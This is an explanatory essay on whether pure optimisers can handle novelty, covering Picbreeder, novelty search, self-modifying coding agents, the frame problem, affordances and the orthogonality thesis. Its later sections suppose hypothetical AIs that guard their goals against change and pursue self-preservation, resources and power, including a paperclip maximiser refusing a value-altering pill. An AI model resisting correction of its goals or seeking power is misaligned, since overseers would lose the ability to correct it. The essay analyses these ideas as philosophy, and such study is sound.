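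Because the networks' input is just a position in the picture, the researchers could show what any neuron computed by drawing its output at every position. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. The trained copy's skull was just as symmetrical, but the layers before its final output were a patchwork with no overall symmetry.

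Kumar and colleagues then changed one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, changing certain weights made the skull open its mouth or wink. In the trained copy, the changes produced meaningless distortions. They found the same contrast with a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the evolved apple network swung the stem from side to side, whereas weights in its trained copy often changed the stem, body and colour together.

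They call the disorder in the trained copies a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because features that should be independent affect each other. They suggest that such networks will be worse at generalising, creating and learning, particularly where training data are scarce. A system might therefore reach its objective perfectly and still have learned in a way that leaves it badly prepared for unforeseen situations.

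The evidence for this last step is indirect. Changing one weight shows which images are close to the one a network currently draws, but it doesn't measure how quickly the network would learn to draw a second skull. Kumar and colleagues also say they are not claiming that Picbreeder's search is superior to conventional training, and they say the best way to learn good representations is still an open question.

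The cause of the difference is uncertain too. The evolved networks had no single target, but they also started small and grew, and people chose which ones to breed from. People like symmetry and tend to select it early, so later images could build on it. Kumar and colleagues point out that Woolley and Stanley's networks became bloated even though NEAT had evolved them, which suggests that the objective is partly responsible. But a large network is not necessarily disorganised, and no experiment has yet separated the effect of having no objective from the effect of human taste.

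It is also unclear how far the finding extends to large language models. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3, a model from 2020, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had learned to add separately for different objects. GPT-4 could do both. It may have learned a single way to add, or it may have learned enough separate rules to cover the cases, and we can't tell which from its correct answers alone.

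The paper also weakens the lesson of the earlier experiment. With the skull as a fixed objective, evolution failed in all 20 runs, but gradient descent reproduced it easily. The layout of the network also mattered, because gradient descent got stuck in all three attempts on the original, irregular wiring. The skull was therefore a deceptive objective only for some combinations of method and network, and Woolley and Stanley's result does not show that making something an objective makes it unreachable.

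### When AI models do the choosing

If Picbreeder succeeded because it had no objective, it should also succeed when the visitors are machines. For *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues rebuilt the site and replaced its visitors with vision-language models, which process both images and text. In the main experiments, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose which images to breed, published the results and rated them, with no target beyond its own preferences. The researchers ran each condition for 2,000 sessions and repeated it six times.

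They compared the resulting collections with the human one on several measures, including how closely the images came to depicting 1,824 everyday objects. Two other measures tracked how varied the images were, one based on their appearance and the other on captions written by a model.

| Who made the choices | Everyday objects depicted | Variety of appearance | Variety of subject |
|---|---|---|---|
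| Random choices throughout | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Model alone | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Model, with 25% random choices | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| Model, with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Human visitors | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

On its own, the model produced more recognisable images than random choice did, but they were hardly more varied. It often published dozens of slight variations on one form, such as a fox or a fishbone. Making a quarter of its choices random increased the variety, as did giving it a different written personality in each session, drawn from a pool of 1,000. With a pool that large, the collection's subjects were slightly more varied than those in the human collection.

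However, between 10% and 20% of the images in the collections with many personalities were dense, uninterpretable patterns, and Earle and colleagues suspect that these inflated the model's variety score. The human collection still looked better to them. They also traced the ancestry of two similar cars, and human visitors seemed to make bigger leaps between images. The human lineage went from a face to an eye to a frog to a car, while the model's passed through a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament.

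More memory didn't reliably help. The model depicted objects best when it had access to only the current step and the one before. With access to ten earlier steps, it kept producing similar images, and several collections filled up with nearly photorealistic soft-drink cans seen from above. Gemini 3 Pro explored less well than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Removing the objective was therefore not enough to reproduce what happened on Picbreeder. A search without a target still needs a way to judge which results are worth building on, and the quality of that judgement makes a large difference. Human visitors had a good sense of what was interesting, but the experiment doesn't show where that sense comes from. A defender of the pure optimiser could say it comes from evolution and upbringing, which both reward people for noticing what is useful.

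### Novelty is also a score

The most direct reply to Lehman and Stanley is that novelty search is itself an optimiser. They write that it "explicitly maximizes novelty", and the sparseness formula stays the same throughout a run. The ranking of behaviours changes, since stopping in a certain corner scores well the first time and badly the hundredth, but decision theory can accommodate this by including past events in the description of an outcome. A system that valued novelty for its own sake could therefore be a pure optimiser.

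The reply is correct, and it rules out the claim that search works best with nothing to maximise. It does not refute Lehman and Stanley's main point, which is that a measure can be good for judging final results but bad for deciding which unfinished attempts to pursue. In Yudkowsky's terms, the mistake is to use the preference ordering as the search ordering.

A pure optimiser need not make this mistake. The researchers in the maze experiment had a fixed goal, which they used to recognise success while novelty guided the search. A warehouse robot could likewise keep delivery time as its final objective, adopt novelty as an instrumental goal for a while, and then pick the fastest route it had found.

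However, the robot would need to recognise when its objective had become a bad guide, and it may not be able to do this from the scores alone. In the hard maze, a robot in a dead end beside the goal scores better than almost all the others, and it can't tell from that score that the way forward leads back through the maze. Deceptive objectives thus give some support to premise 2 of the disputed argument, that a pure optimiser has no imagination. They support it for systems that use the objective to judge every step, and for systems that can't tell when to stop doing so.

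### Getting lost, and mixing the two

Novelty search also has a weakness, which Lehman and Stanley demonstrated by removing two outer walls from the hard maze. Robots could then wander into empty space, where every new stopping place counted as novel but gave no information about the maze. Novelty search solved this version in only 5 of 100 runs and objective-based search in 2, a difference that was not significant. Novelty is no better a guide than a deceptive objective when there are endless ways to be different and few of them are useful.

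This is a serious limitation because environments outside the laboratory have few boundaries. Lehman and Stanley caution against concluding that novelty search is "better" than objective-based search. They suggest combining the two, for instance by using novelty to find a rough solution and the objective to refine it.

Novak and Richmond-Crosset (2017), in *Evolutionary Algorithms using Combined Objective and Novelty Search in Unconstrained Space*, tried the simplest combination in mazes without outer walls. They scored each robot by

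$$\text{score} = (1-w)\times\text{objective} + w\times\text{novelty}$$

with $w = 0.5$, so that both parts counted equally. On the medium maze, the mixture took 14.6 generations on average, compared with 29.3 for novelty alone and 35.8 for the objective alone. On the hard maze, it failed to find a solution within 250 generations in 9% of runs, while the objective failed in 36% and novelty in 64%. This was a small student project with only 11 runs per method on the hard maze, where the differences in speed were not statistically significant. On the easy maze, all three methods did equally well, as one would expect if a mixture helps only when the objective misleads.

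Another mixture, Lehman and Stanley's version of novelty search, excludes any candidate below a minimum standard and rewards novelty among the rest. According to Novak and Richmond-Crosset, it beat both pure methods on a deceptive maze. MAP-Elites, the algorithm behind the robot that walked on its elbows, also combines performance with variety. A stock of varied gaits found this way has helped a walking robot cope with damage. Earle and colleagues note that adding this kind of search also helps evolution reach known Picbreeder images, the task at which Woolley and Stanley's algorithm mostly failed.

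A person can give novelty search the direction it lacks. In *Novelty-assisted Interactive Evolution Of Control Behaviors*, Woolley (2012) let a user pick interesting robots and then ask for a new generation of their novel descendants. In a deceptive maze, this combination found solutions faster than novelty search alone, and with simpler networks. As on Picbreeder, much of the benefit may have come from the user's judgement. A user who can see the whole maze may notice that a robot has turned down a promising corridor long before any score reflects it.

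### Agents that rewrite their own code

Current work on AI systems that improve themselves also combines measured performance with preserved variety. The original idea was the *Gödel machine*, described by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2003. It is a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility. This makes it close to a pure optimiser. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), researchers could not build a workable version until they had powerful agents based on language models.

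*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) presents a system that tests changes to its own code instead of proving they will help. It begins with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. The system picks an agent, lets it modify its own code, and tests the result. It adds the new agent to an archive if the agent runs and can still edit code, which it must do to make further changes. Later modifications can start from any agent in the archive, not just the latest or the best.

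Researchers can test whether the archive matters by running the same system without it, so that each new agent replaces its predecessor. If the full system does better, the result fits the idea of stepping stones, because the archive can keep a change that brings no immediate benefit until a later change makes use of it. The result also fits a more ordinary explanation, which is that the archive lets the system return to an earlier agent after a bad modification.

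*Hyperagents* (2026), a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, makes the same comparison with a version that has no archive. It also lets the agents rewrite the procedure that generates instructions for self-improvement. People wrote that procedure in the original system, and it stayed fixed. A further control keeps the procedure fixed in the new system, to separate the agents' gains at their tasks from their gains at improving themselves. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* credits this line of work with better performance across several domains.

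Neither system abandons objectives in the way the title of Lehman and Stanley's paper suggests. Tests still measure how well the agents perform, and in the Darwin Gödel Machine the rules for keeping agents and choosing parents are fixed. The archive makes an agent's survival depend less on its current score, so an agent that does poorly on the current tests may still be there when a new task makes it useful. But the system can't detect that usefulness until somebody sets the task.

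## The view that possibilities cannot be listed in advance

Every search described so far took place in a space that somebody had fixed, such as the floor of a maze or the pictures a small network can produce. Some philosophers, biologists and computer scientists see this as the real weakness of a pure optimiser. They argue that finding the best option in a given set does not help with anything outside the set, and that nobody can list every possibility. On this view, an optimiser may be ingenious but cannot invent new concepts or goals.

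### The frame problem

In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, two pioneers of logic-based AI, noticed that a robot reasoning in logic needs statements about what its actions leave unchanged. For example, the statement "Moving the box changes its position" does not imply that the walls keep their colour. A robot with 50 actions and 200 facts to track might need nearly 10,000 such statements. This was the original *frame problem*. Logicians later found compact ways to state that facts persist unless something changes them.

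The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) that a harder problem underlies this one, illustrating it with three imaginary robots. Each has to rescue its spare battery, which is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 has this information but doesn't deduce that moving the wagon will also move the bomb. Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. It has just proved that removing the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and has started another useless proof, when the bomb explodes. The last robot, R2D1, sorts implications into relevant and irrelevant ones. It is still outside the room, listing thousands of irrelevant implications to ignore, when its bomb goes off.

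All of these robots have the concepts they need. R1's world model includes the bomb from the start, so the explosion is not unforeseen by the agent in the sense used here. The difficulty is that a rich model has far too many implications, and a robot that checks whether each one matters uses up the time it was trying to save.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of AI research, argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that no set of rules can specify which facts are relevant. A program for betting on horses might do well using each horse's age, jockey and past results, but on some days the decisive fact will be that a horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. A programmer could add a rule about allergies, but the program would then need another rule for when to apply it, and so on without end. According to Dreyfus, people avoid this regress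 because they handle situations through bodily skill and a background of concerns that they never had to state as facts.

This is a strong objection to programs made of handwritten rules, which many AI researchers were building at the time, but a weaker one to systems that learn what to attend to. MuZero, for example, learned which moves deserve attention through practice, without handwritten rules of relevance. Dreyfus later took neural networks more seriously, though he doubted that they would generalise as people do without a similar body and similar needs. What a system learns to attend to also depends on what has been relevant before, so a warehouse robot trained on dry floors may ignore a puddle.

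### Uses that nobody can list

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, base their argument on what objects can be used for. They use the psychologist James Gibson's term *affordance* for an opportunity that something offers an agent. One can set out the argument as follows:

1. An object's uses depend on the agent, its abilities and its aims.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance.
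3. An algorithm works in a space of possibilities that its program fixes in advance.
4. So an algorithm cannot take advantage of genuinely new uses.
5. Organisms can, and do.
6. So AI built from algorithms will not reach true general intelligence.

Kauffman's usual example for the second step is a screwdriver. Someone can use it to drive screws, open a tin of paint, or wedge a door, or can tie it to a stick and spear a fish. These uses have no natural order, and nobody can deduce a new one from those already known.

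The example is convincing, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Nobody can list all the whole numbers either, yet a short program can test whether any of them is prime. An algorithm needs only a way to generate and assess possibilities, not a list of them. Suppose the warehouse robot's model predicts that heavy sacks stay where they are and that water doesn't easily pass through packed sand. The robot could then discover by simulation that a sack of sand will hold back a leak, even if its program mentions sacks only as stock. The argument is stronger when the model has no variable for water, because the robot then can't represent any arrangement of sacks and shelves as a dam. But that limit comes from what the model represents, and the fact that nobody can list every use doesn't show that the model can never gain new variables.

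Roli and his co-authors also need a reason why organisms are different. Jaeger (2023) gives one in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, arguing that living systems can set their own goals because they are *autopoietic*, meaning that they manufacture themselves. In the LessWrong discussion *Thoughts on paper "How Organisms Come to Know the World"*, one commenter objected to a related claim, that only organisms act from the "historicity of internal organization". The commenter took this to be an obscure name for memory, which they said language models have in their gigabytes of weights.

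The commenter's objection overlooks part of the claim, because a system can have a memory without having made itself. But Jaeger's point explains at most where an organism's goals come from. It does not show that an agent needs goals of its own to see that a sack can stop water, and the robot already has a goal that the water obstructs.

In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) develop a more cautious biological version of this view. They define open-endedness as a system's ability to rebuild the variables, measurements, means of action and norms that determine its future possibilities, rather than move around in a fixed space. They regard internally grounded purpose as one sign of agency among several, and do not claim that it separates every organism from every possible machine. On their account, we find out whether an artificial system qualifies by examining how it is organised.

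### Deutsch on new explanations

The physicist David Deutsch has a separate argument that does not depend on life. In his essay *Creative Blocks* (2012), he compares two programming jobs. The first is to write a program that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, for which a programmer can specify the correct output for each input in advance. The second is to write a program that produces a new explanation of dark matter. If the specification lists the acceptable explanations, none of them will be new, because whoever wrote the list has already thought of them.

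Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that people create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses. He argues that extrapolating from experience is not enough. For example, he had seen thousands of calendars on which the year began with 19, and then one day it began with 20. The standards people use to criticise a guess are also guesses, so people can criticise those too. *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) applies this view to artificial minds and opposes tying them to aims that other people have set. It argues that a mind bound to a given reward could not question the standard used to score its ideas, so it would stop learning where that standard was wrong.

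The dark matter example shows only that a list of answers is not enough. An objective is a test, and a test can accept answers its author never imagined. A proof checker, for example, can accept a correct proof of a theorem that nobody had proved before.

Deutsch argues more convincingly that nobody has a complete test for explanations. Many of Newton's contemporaries thought that a force acting across empty space explained nothing, and physicists eventually changed their standard and kept the theory. A system that scored explanations by the older standard would have rejected the best one available. Those physicists may still have changed an instrumental standard to serve an older aim, such as predicting the motion of the planets. Yudkowsky's account of moral change left open whether there is always such an aim.

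### Forming concepts and knowing which to keep

Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, describe the problem in terms that researchers could in principle test. They identify a *vocabulary gap*, the difficulty of inventing new basic concepts instead of recombining existing ones, and a *verifier gap*, the difficulty of judging which new concepts are worth keeping. To illustrate the vocabulary gap, they imagine showing five apples, seven chairs and three people to a model never trained on mathematics. They ask whether it would form the concept of number and reuse it, and answer that no current system does this.

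They propose two conditions for a useful new concept $\pi$. The first is that it repays its cost over a family of problems $F$:

$$L(\pi) + \sum_{f \in F} L'(f) < \sum_{f \in F} L(f)$$

Here $L(\pi)$ is the length of the concept's definition. $L(f)$ is the length of the shortest solution to problem $f$ that the system can find within its search budget using the old vocabulary, and $L'(f)$ is the corresponding length once the concept is available. The second condition is that the concept lets the system solve, within its budget, some problem that it previously could not.

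Suppose the robot's plans for eight wet-floor deliveries each take 30 symbols, or 240 in total. Defining a concept of water depth takes 50 symbols but shortens each plan to 12, so the total falls to 50 + 96 = 146. With only two such deliveries, the total would rise from 60 to 74. A concept that applies only to a rare event may therefore never save effort, and the case for having one rests on the second condition.

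As written, however, the two conditions do not work together. Cao and Yang assign infinite length to any problem the system can't solve within its budget. If even one problem was unsolvable before, the right-hand side of the first condition is infinite, so a concept that makes every problem solvable passes however large it makes the left-hand side. If one problem remains unsolvable, both sides are infinite and even an excellent concept fails. The first condition works as intended only when applied to problems that were already solvable. Cao and Yang acknowledge that their formal definitions need further work.

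The verifier gap also has two forms. The first is slow feedback. In drug development, for example, people know what success is but may wait years to observe it, and cheaper provisional tests can help. The second, deeper form arises when a concept's value lies in questions that nobody can yet ask. Cao and Yang give entropy, gene and algorithm as examples of concepts whose full worth appeared only in later theories and technologies.

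The history of these concepts is weaker evidence against fixed objectives than Cao and Yang suggest. Rudolf Clausius introduced entropy in 1865 while working on the theory of heat, where it was immediately useful. A system optimising an objective fixed at that time could have kept the concept for that use, even if nobody could have predicted its importance for communication engineering.

### A theorem about closed systems

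The boldest recent claim is a theorem in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, a preprint by Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026). The preprint concludes that open-ended intelligence cannot be reduced to optimisation within a fixed representation. Five of its seven authors work at the company GaiaLogic.

They describe the development of an intelligence as a sequence of formal systems $F_0, F_1, F_2, \dots$, each with its own language and axioms. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that every consistent system of the kind they consider has statements it can neither prove nor refute. A successor can settle some of these, but it will have undecidable statements of its own. Their theorem is about how much information the whole history $H_n = (F_0, \dots, F_n)$ contains, measured by its *Kolmogorov complexity* $K$, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it.

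The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The machine has a finite description of its states, a fixed computable rule for moving from one state to the next, and a fixed starting state.
- The machine is closed, so it produces its history from that starting state alone, without any input.
- Its history has *persistent algorithmic novelty*. Each new system contains information that no short program could derive from the earlier ones, and the amount is at least $c + \gamma \log_2 n$ bits, where $c$ and $\gamma$ are positive constants.

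The assumption of persistent novelty makes the information in the history grow in proportion to the number of steps:

$$K(H_n) \ge K(H_0) + cn$$

But anyone who has the machine's rule $\Theta$ and starting state $\sigma_0$ can reproduce the history by running the machine. They need only those two things and the number of steps, so

$$K(H_n) \le K(\Theta, \sigma_0) + 2\log_2 n + \text{constant}$$

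The lower bound eventually exceeds the upper bound. If the machine's description takes 1,000 bits and each step adds one bit, then, ignoring small constants, the bounds conflict from step 1,020 onwards. Therefore, no machine of this kind can produce such a history.

The proof is sound, but its conclusion rests on the assumption of persistent novelty. Under that assumption, the history keeps gaining information that the past does not supply, so a machine with nothing except its past cannot produce that history. For the same reason, a computer without any input cannot print an endless sequence of truly random coin tosses.

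Coin tosses also show that this kind of novelty has little to do with intelligence. Suppose a machine settles one undecidable statement at each step by tossing a coin. The machine learns nothing, but its history will almost certainly gain about one bit per step. That is enough to satisfy a weaker, averaged form of the assumption, which Hegelich and colleagues say also suffices.

The theorem does not involve an objective. It applies equally to a closed machine that rewrites its own goals, because a program that changes itself by a fixed rule is still a fixed program. A pure optimiser with a camera is outside the theorem's scope because it constantly receives outside information. News of a flood would reach the robot through its sensors, so the theorem gives no reason to think that the robot can't learn from the flood.

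Another argument by Hegelich and colleagues does concern objectives. They assume that more experience never reduces the best performance possible for a given purpose, and that this performance has an upper limit. On these assumptions, performance levels off because the purpose determines which signals count as relevant, and only a change in what counts can raise the limit. They conclude that an open-ended system must be able to transform its own purposes. But a robot at the limit is delivering goods about as well as its information allows. Although it may have stopped developing, it has not failed at its objective, and a flood that delays deliveries is relevant to that objective from the start.

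### Can a finite language describe everything new?

One reply to all these arguments is that a fixed vocabulary need not limit what a system can describe. English can form an unlimited number of sentences from 26 letters, and a programming language with a few dozen instructions can express any computation. The extreme case is a universal prior, which gives some probability to every computable hypothesis.

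Hegelich and colleagues accept that a short program can generate every possible history by running all programs in turn, but argue that this isn't intelligence, because intelligence has to select. Cao and Yang similarly argue that recombination requires the units being combined to exist already, and that a solution may be expressible in a language but too long for any realistic search to find.

These are good answers, but they change the claim. If a robot's language can describe water in terms of sensor readings, the possibility is already in its space, though its search may not reach it in time. A new concept helps by making the description shorter. This is the problem of search ordering again, and improving the ordering does not require a different final objective. Roli and his co-authors would reject this description of their problem, since they deny that any fixed set of terms covers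 the uses of things. Their case therefore depends on showing that some uses are ones that no description in physical terms could lead a system to discover.

### New concepts and a fixed objective

Another reply is that a system can learn new concepts while its objective stays the same. Cao and Yang themselves give the example of DreamCoder, a system that writes programs to solve sets of problems. DreamCoder looks for fragments that recur in its solutions and turns them into reusable functions, which it then uses to solve further problems.

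Cao and Yang answer that DreamCoder works in a narrow formal setting, where people supply the problems and the method of evaluation. They place it on the third of their four levels of autonomy. The fourth and highest level is for systems that also revise their own standards of evaluation, and they find no current AI system that clearly belongs there.

Cao and Yang also consider rewarding curiosity, measured by how much a system improves at compressing its experience. A system with this fixed objective would look for situations that its present concepts describe badly but that it could learn to describe better. Cao and Yang call this the closest existing approach to valuing a change of representation, but they say the system still cannot tell whether a concept will matter for tasks it can't yet express. Human scientists can't tell either. Cao and Yang point out that science partly overcomes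 this problem because many researchers follow their curiosity in different directions, and some of their apparently useless ideas turn out to be valuable. An optimiser could also keep apparently useless concepts because some might prove valuable later.

Allowing a system to revise its own standards also carries a risk, because it can widen them in a way that makes its judgement worse. Eurisko, an early discovery program by Douglas Lenat, could change its rules of thumb, including those for judging what was worth pursuing. According to Cao and Yang, some rules became parasitic and took over the criterion used to score them.

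Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, describes a more controlled way for an agent to make its own objectives. The agent chooses a goal, receives a reward only when it reaches that goal, and afterwards chooses another. A higher-level *subjective function* guides these choices, and it depends on the agent's own state as well as on the world. In Gershman's main example, the function is the expected prediction error, which for goal $g$ and situation $s$ comes to

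$$U_g(s) = V_g(s) - \hat V_g(s)$$

$V_g(s)$ is the future reward that the agent's way of acting will actually bring, with later rewards counting for less, and $\hat V_g(s)$ is the agent's current estimate of it. If the agent has mastered a goal worth 0.8 and estimates its value correctly, the difference is zero and the goal no longer attracts it. An impossible goal that it correctly values at zero doesn't attract it either. If it values a goal at 0.3 but could learn to achieve it for 0.7, the difference is 0.4, so it pursues that goal.

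Gershman wants such a function to lead the agent through many goals efficiently, to reuse calculations it already makes, and to be hard to cheat. For example, an agent that declared everything rewarding would gain nothing, because nothing would then surprise it. He also wants the function not to depend on awkward choices about how to describe the agent's situation. As partial support, he cites experiments in which four- and five-year-olds had to get a pencil from a wall. Most of those told to fetch one took a pencil within easy reach, but those invited to make a game of it tended to jump for a high one. Gershman interprets such play as the efficient pursuit of a goal the children had chosen for themselves.

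An agent of this kind would change its immediate goals constantly, but its rule for choosing them would stay fixed. Gershman concedes that one can rewrite any such two-level arrangement as a single ordinary decision problem by including the agent's internal state in the description of the situation. In that form, the agent is a pure optimiser with an unusual objective. He also says the proposal isn't yet a practical algorithm. Nor would it close the vocabulary gap by itself, since the possible goals in his worked example are states the agent can already represent. A robot without a variable for water could not choose a dry floor as its next goal.

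### Brains are finite too

If finite machines can't cope with novelty, it is hard to see how people can, since a brain is also a finite physical system. Hegelich and colleagues accept this consequence and apply their theorem to individual people and to closed groups. They say that novelty must come from outside the individual, through other people and lasting records such as writing. Records remove the limit on how much a group can retain, but by the theorem's own reasoning, unlimited storage adds no information unless something new arrives from the world. On this account, an optimiser connected to the world and to other agents could overcome the limit in the same way as people.

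Roli and his co-authors cannot give this answer, because they hold that only organisms can exploit new affordances. They base this claim on how organisms are organised, not on their size. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, whose work influenced this tradition, went further and argued that no computer model can completely capture an organism, but other theorists dispute his proof. If a sufficiently detailed simulation could reproduce what a person does on seeing a flood, including reaching for a sack of sand, then an algorithm could find new uses for objects, whether or not it was alive.

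Deutsch argues from the laws of physics that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can imitate any physical object, including a brain. He therefore thinks artificial general intelligence is possible, and objects only to binding it to a given reward. Evolution gave people something like rewards, such as hunger and pain, but people can fast or endure pain for the sake of an idea. Deutsch takes this as a sign that human minds are not bound to their rewards. A defender of the pure optimiser could reply that another, stronger reward is at work, but unless they can specify it in advance, no behaviour could count against their claim.

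## The view that general capability beats a narrow final goal

If the freedom to question its goals makes a mind more capable, that freedom should help it win against other minds. A comment on *On the Impossibility of Intelligent Paperclip Maximizers*, a LessWrong forum post, predicts that an army run by general intelligences would beat one run by specialised systems, because war requires tactical command, logistics, and knowing one's own limits and which tasks to delegate. The prediction also rests on "unforeseen" advantages of intelligence, which only the outcome of such contests could confirm.

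These are good reasons to want a capable army, but they have little to do with its final goal. A general who never doubts that the war is worth winning can still doubt a plan, a map or an informant. One commenter replied that the best war-winning AI would presumably not need to question its goal. The author's armies differ in ability from the start, whereas a fair test would need two armies with the same sensors, computing power and ability to learn that differed only in their final goals.

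The post links a fixed final goal to limited intelligence by listing what a paperclip maximiser would lack, including doubt, imagination, coherence and awareness of its own ignorance. The author accepts that a "quick fix" might deal with some of these gaps, but doubts that a system with all of them could still be generally intelligent. However, most of the gaps amount to the same thing, which is that the maximiser can't reject its final goal. That is the only thing it can't do. It can doubt its beliefs, notice that it knows too little metallurgy and combine ideas from distant fields, since all of this leads to more paperclips. The post doesn't explain how being unable to reject its goal would damage the rest of its thinking.

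### Ability and ethics

The post also claims that a highly intelligent system would very probably have ethical goals, because suffering is objectively bad for whoever suffers and a system that reasons well should recognise this. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that an AI would need mathematics to take over the world, and that a mind that could discover mathematical facts could presumably discover moral facts too.

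A system that understands what people care about might still not act on it. A commenter on the LessWrong post asked whether the problem with psychopaths is really that they aren't smart enough to know that people dislike pain. *Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, makes the same point with a machine whose only goal is to make tiny titanium cubes. The machine may understand happiness perfectly well, but its goal doesn't include happiness, so it makes no factual mistake by ignoring it.

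The claim about ability doesn't depend on the claim about ethics. A ruthless system with broad interests might well win the war, and the post's author concedes that some "smart goals" could conflict with human interests.

### What the orthogonality thesis says

According to *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, the example uses paperclips because nobody is likely to build such a machine and the goal arouses little emotion, unlike curing cancer or winning a war. The example illustrates the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) states in *The Superintelligent Will* as a claim about what is possible in principle. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows for some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay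 intelligent for long.

In its logical form, the orthogonality thesis is that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist. Bostrom adds that this doesn't make it easy to give a superintelligent system whatever goal one likes. He also argues that the thesis could still be true if we discovered moral facts that motivate every fully rational agent, because an agent might plan superbly and still lack something else that full rationality requires.

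Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, also presents a *strong form* of the thesis, which says that an agent with a given goal need be no more complicated or inefficient than the goal itself requires. The supporting thought experiment is that aliens offer to pay a million dollars for each paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make lots of paperclips, so an agent that wanted them for their own sake should be able to do at least as well. The strong form would be false if such an agent had to be less intelligent to avoid noticing that its goal was pointless.

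The thought experiment is persuasive about planning but less so about learning. The people in it already have broad knowledge and curiosity, which they acquired while pursuing many other things. The thought experiment doesn't show that a system with no goal but paperclips would have acquired the same abilities.

The *empirical form* is the claim that the systems produced by realistic training, self-modification and competition could keep crude goals however capable they became. This claim is the one that matters in practice to anyone worried about paperclip maximisers, and someone can reject it while accepting the logical form. The two essays that tie intelligence to ethics and Morari's *Intelligence Entails Ethics* cast doubt even on the logical form.

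### Land's argument from selection

The philosopher Nick Land rejects the idea that intelligence can serve any goal equally well. Drives towards self-preservation, resources and greater ability are usually thought of as instrumental, but Land regards them as the only goals that last. On his view, intelligence ultimately pursues more intelligence. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), by a writer who uses the name lumpenspace, restates this view as an argument about competition. It accepts the logical form of the thesis and attacks the empirical one. One can set out its steps as follows:

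1. An agent expresses its goal in the concepts of its world model.
2. As the agent learns, these concepts change, and it has to translate its goal into the new ones.
3. Translating a crude goal, and protecting it from change, uses resources.
4. Agents that pursue intelligence and open options for their own sake avoid these costs, so they tend to win.
5. After enough competition, what began as a means has hardened into an end.

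Suppose a maximiser starts with a model in which a paperclip is a piece of bent wire that holds paper together. It later learns physics and describes the world as particles and fields. If $U$ is its original objective, it now needs a translation $\tau$ that finds the paperclips in a physical state $s$, so that it can compute

$$U'(s) = U(\tau(s))$$

Computing the translation $\tau$ takes effort, and some cases may have no clear answer. A sceptic commenting on the Arbital entry wondered whether a maximiser might interpret the word "paperclip" more loosely once it learned that electrostatic forces can hold papers together. lumpenspace accepts that the translation is possible, but expects a maximiser that has to perform it to lose to rivals that seek power more directly.

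This disadvantage is probably real, but it may be small. The maximiser doesn't have to count paperclips in every plan. It can judge a plan for a mine by how much steel the mine will supply, and translate its objective only when it needs to check what counts as the finished product. Its rivals have a translation problem too, because "intelligence" and "open options" aren't basic terms of physics either. An agent that tries to keep many futures open has to decide which futures count as different.

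A maximiser also has to keep its goal while it improves itself. Arbital compares this to Gandhi refusing a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he foresees the murders and objects to them now. LessWrong's entry *Paperclip maximizer* similarly says that the machine would not change its goal, since this would result in fewer paperclips. Land imagines a different pill, which would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he could not predict without taking it. Land thinks anyone who refuses this pill puts something above thought itself.

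A pure optimiser can assess Land's pill without choosing between its goal and thought. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a paperclip maximiser's goal would survive the pill, in which case the pill would multiply its output by a thousand, and that otherwise there would be no paperclips. Its expected output is then a hundred times what it would be without the pill, so it should take the pill unless it can find a safer way to become more intelligent. It would then probably lose its goal. An agent that protects its goal whenever doing so serves that goal may therefore still give it up, and here Land has a better case than the original Gandhi example suggests. But this calculation doesn't show that the new goal would be intelligence.

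The claim that means become ends rests mainly on human history. lumpenspace points out that evolution gave people drives to explore and to gain status, and that these have led to rockets, abstract mathematics and people who ruin their lives over chess. This is good evidence that goals can grow well beyond their origins, but weaker evidence that the new goals outcompete others, because people also build monasteries and use birth control, which are poor ways to leave descendants. Early humans couldn't calculate how much exploration would help them reproduce, so it was useful for them to enjoy exploring. A modern designer can build a planner that calculates the benefits of exploring and so has less need to enjoy it.

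The essay lists some findings that would count against its view, including that models keep their literal training targets as their understanding of the world changes, and that agents seeking intelligence routinely lose to agents with rigid goals in complex environments. It reports no tests of either. One commenter agreed with its prediction that capable systems would develop more abstract motives, but had trouble making that prediction concrete enough to bet on.

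### Goals that are hard to separate from beliefs

Jessica Taylor's *obliqueness thesis* is more modest. Taylor argues that an agent's mind doesn't divide neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which stay the same. She concludes that greater intelligence will tend to change an agent's values, but won't lead all agents to the same ones. She therefore rejects both the strong form of the orthogonality thesis and Land's view that their values would converge.

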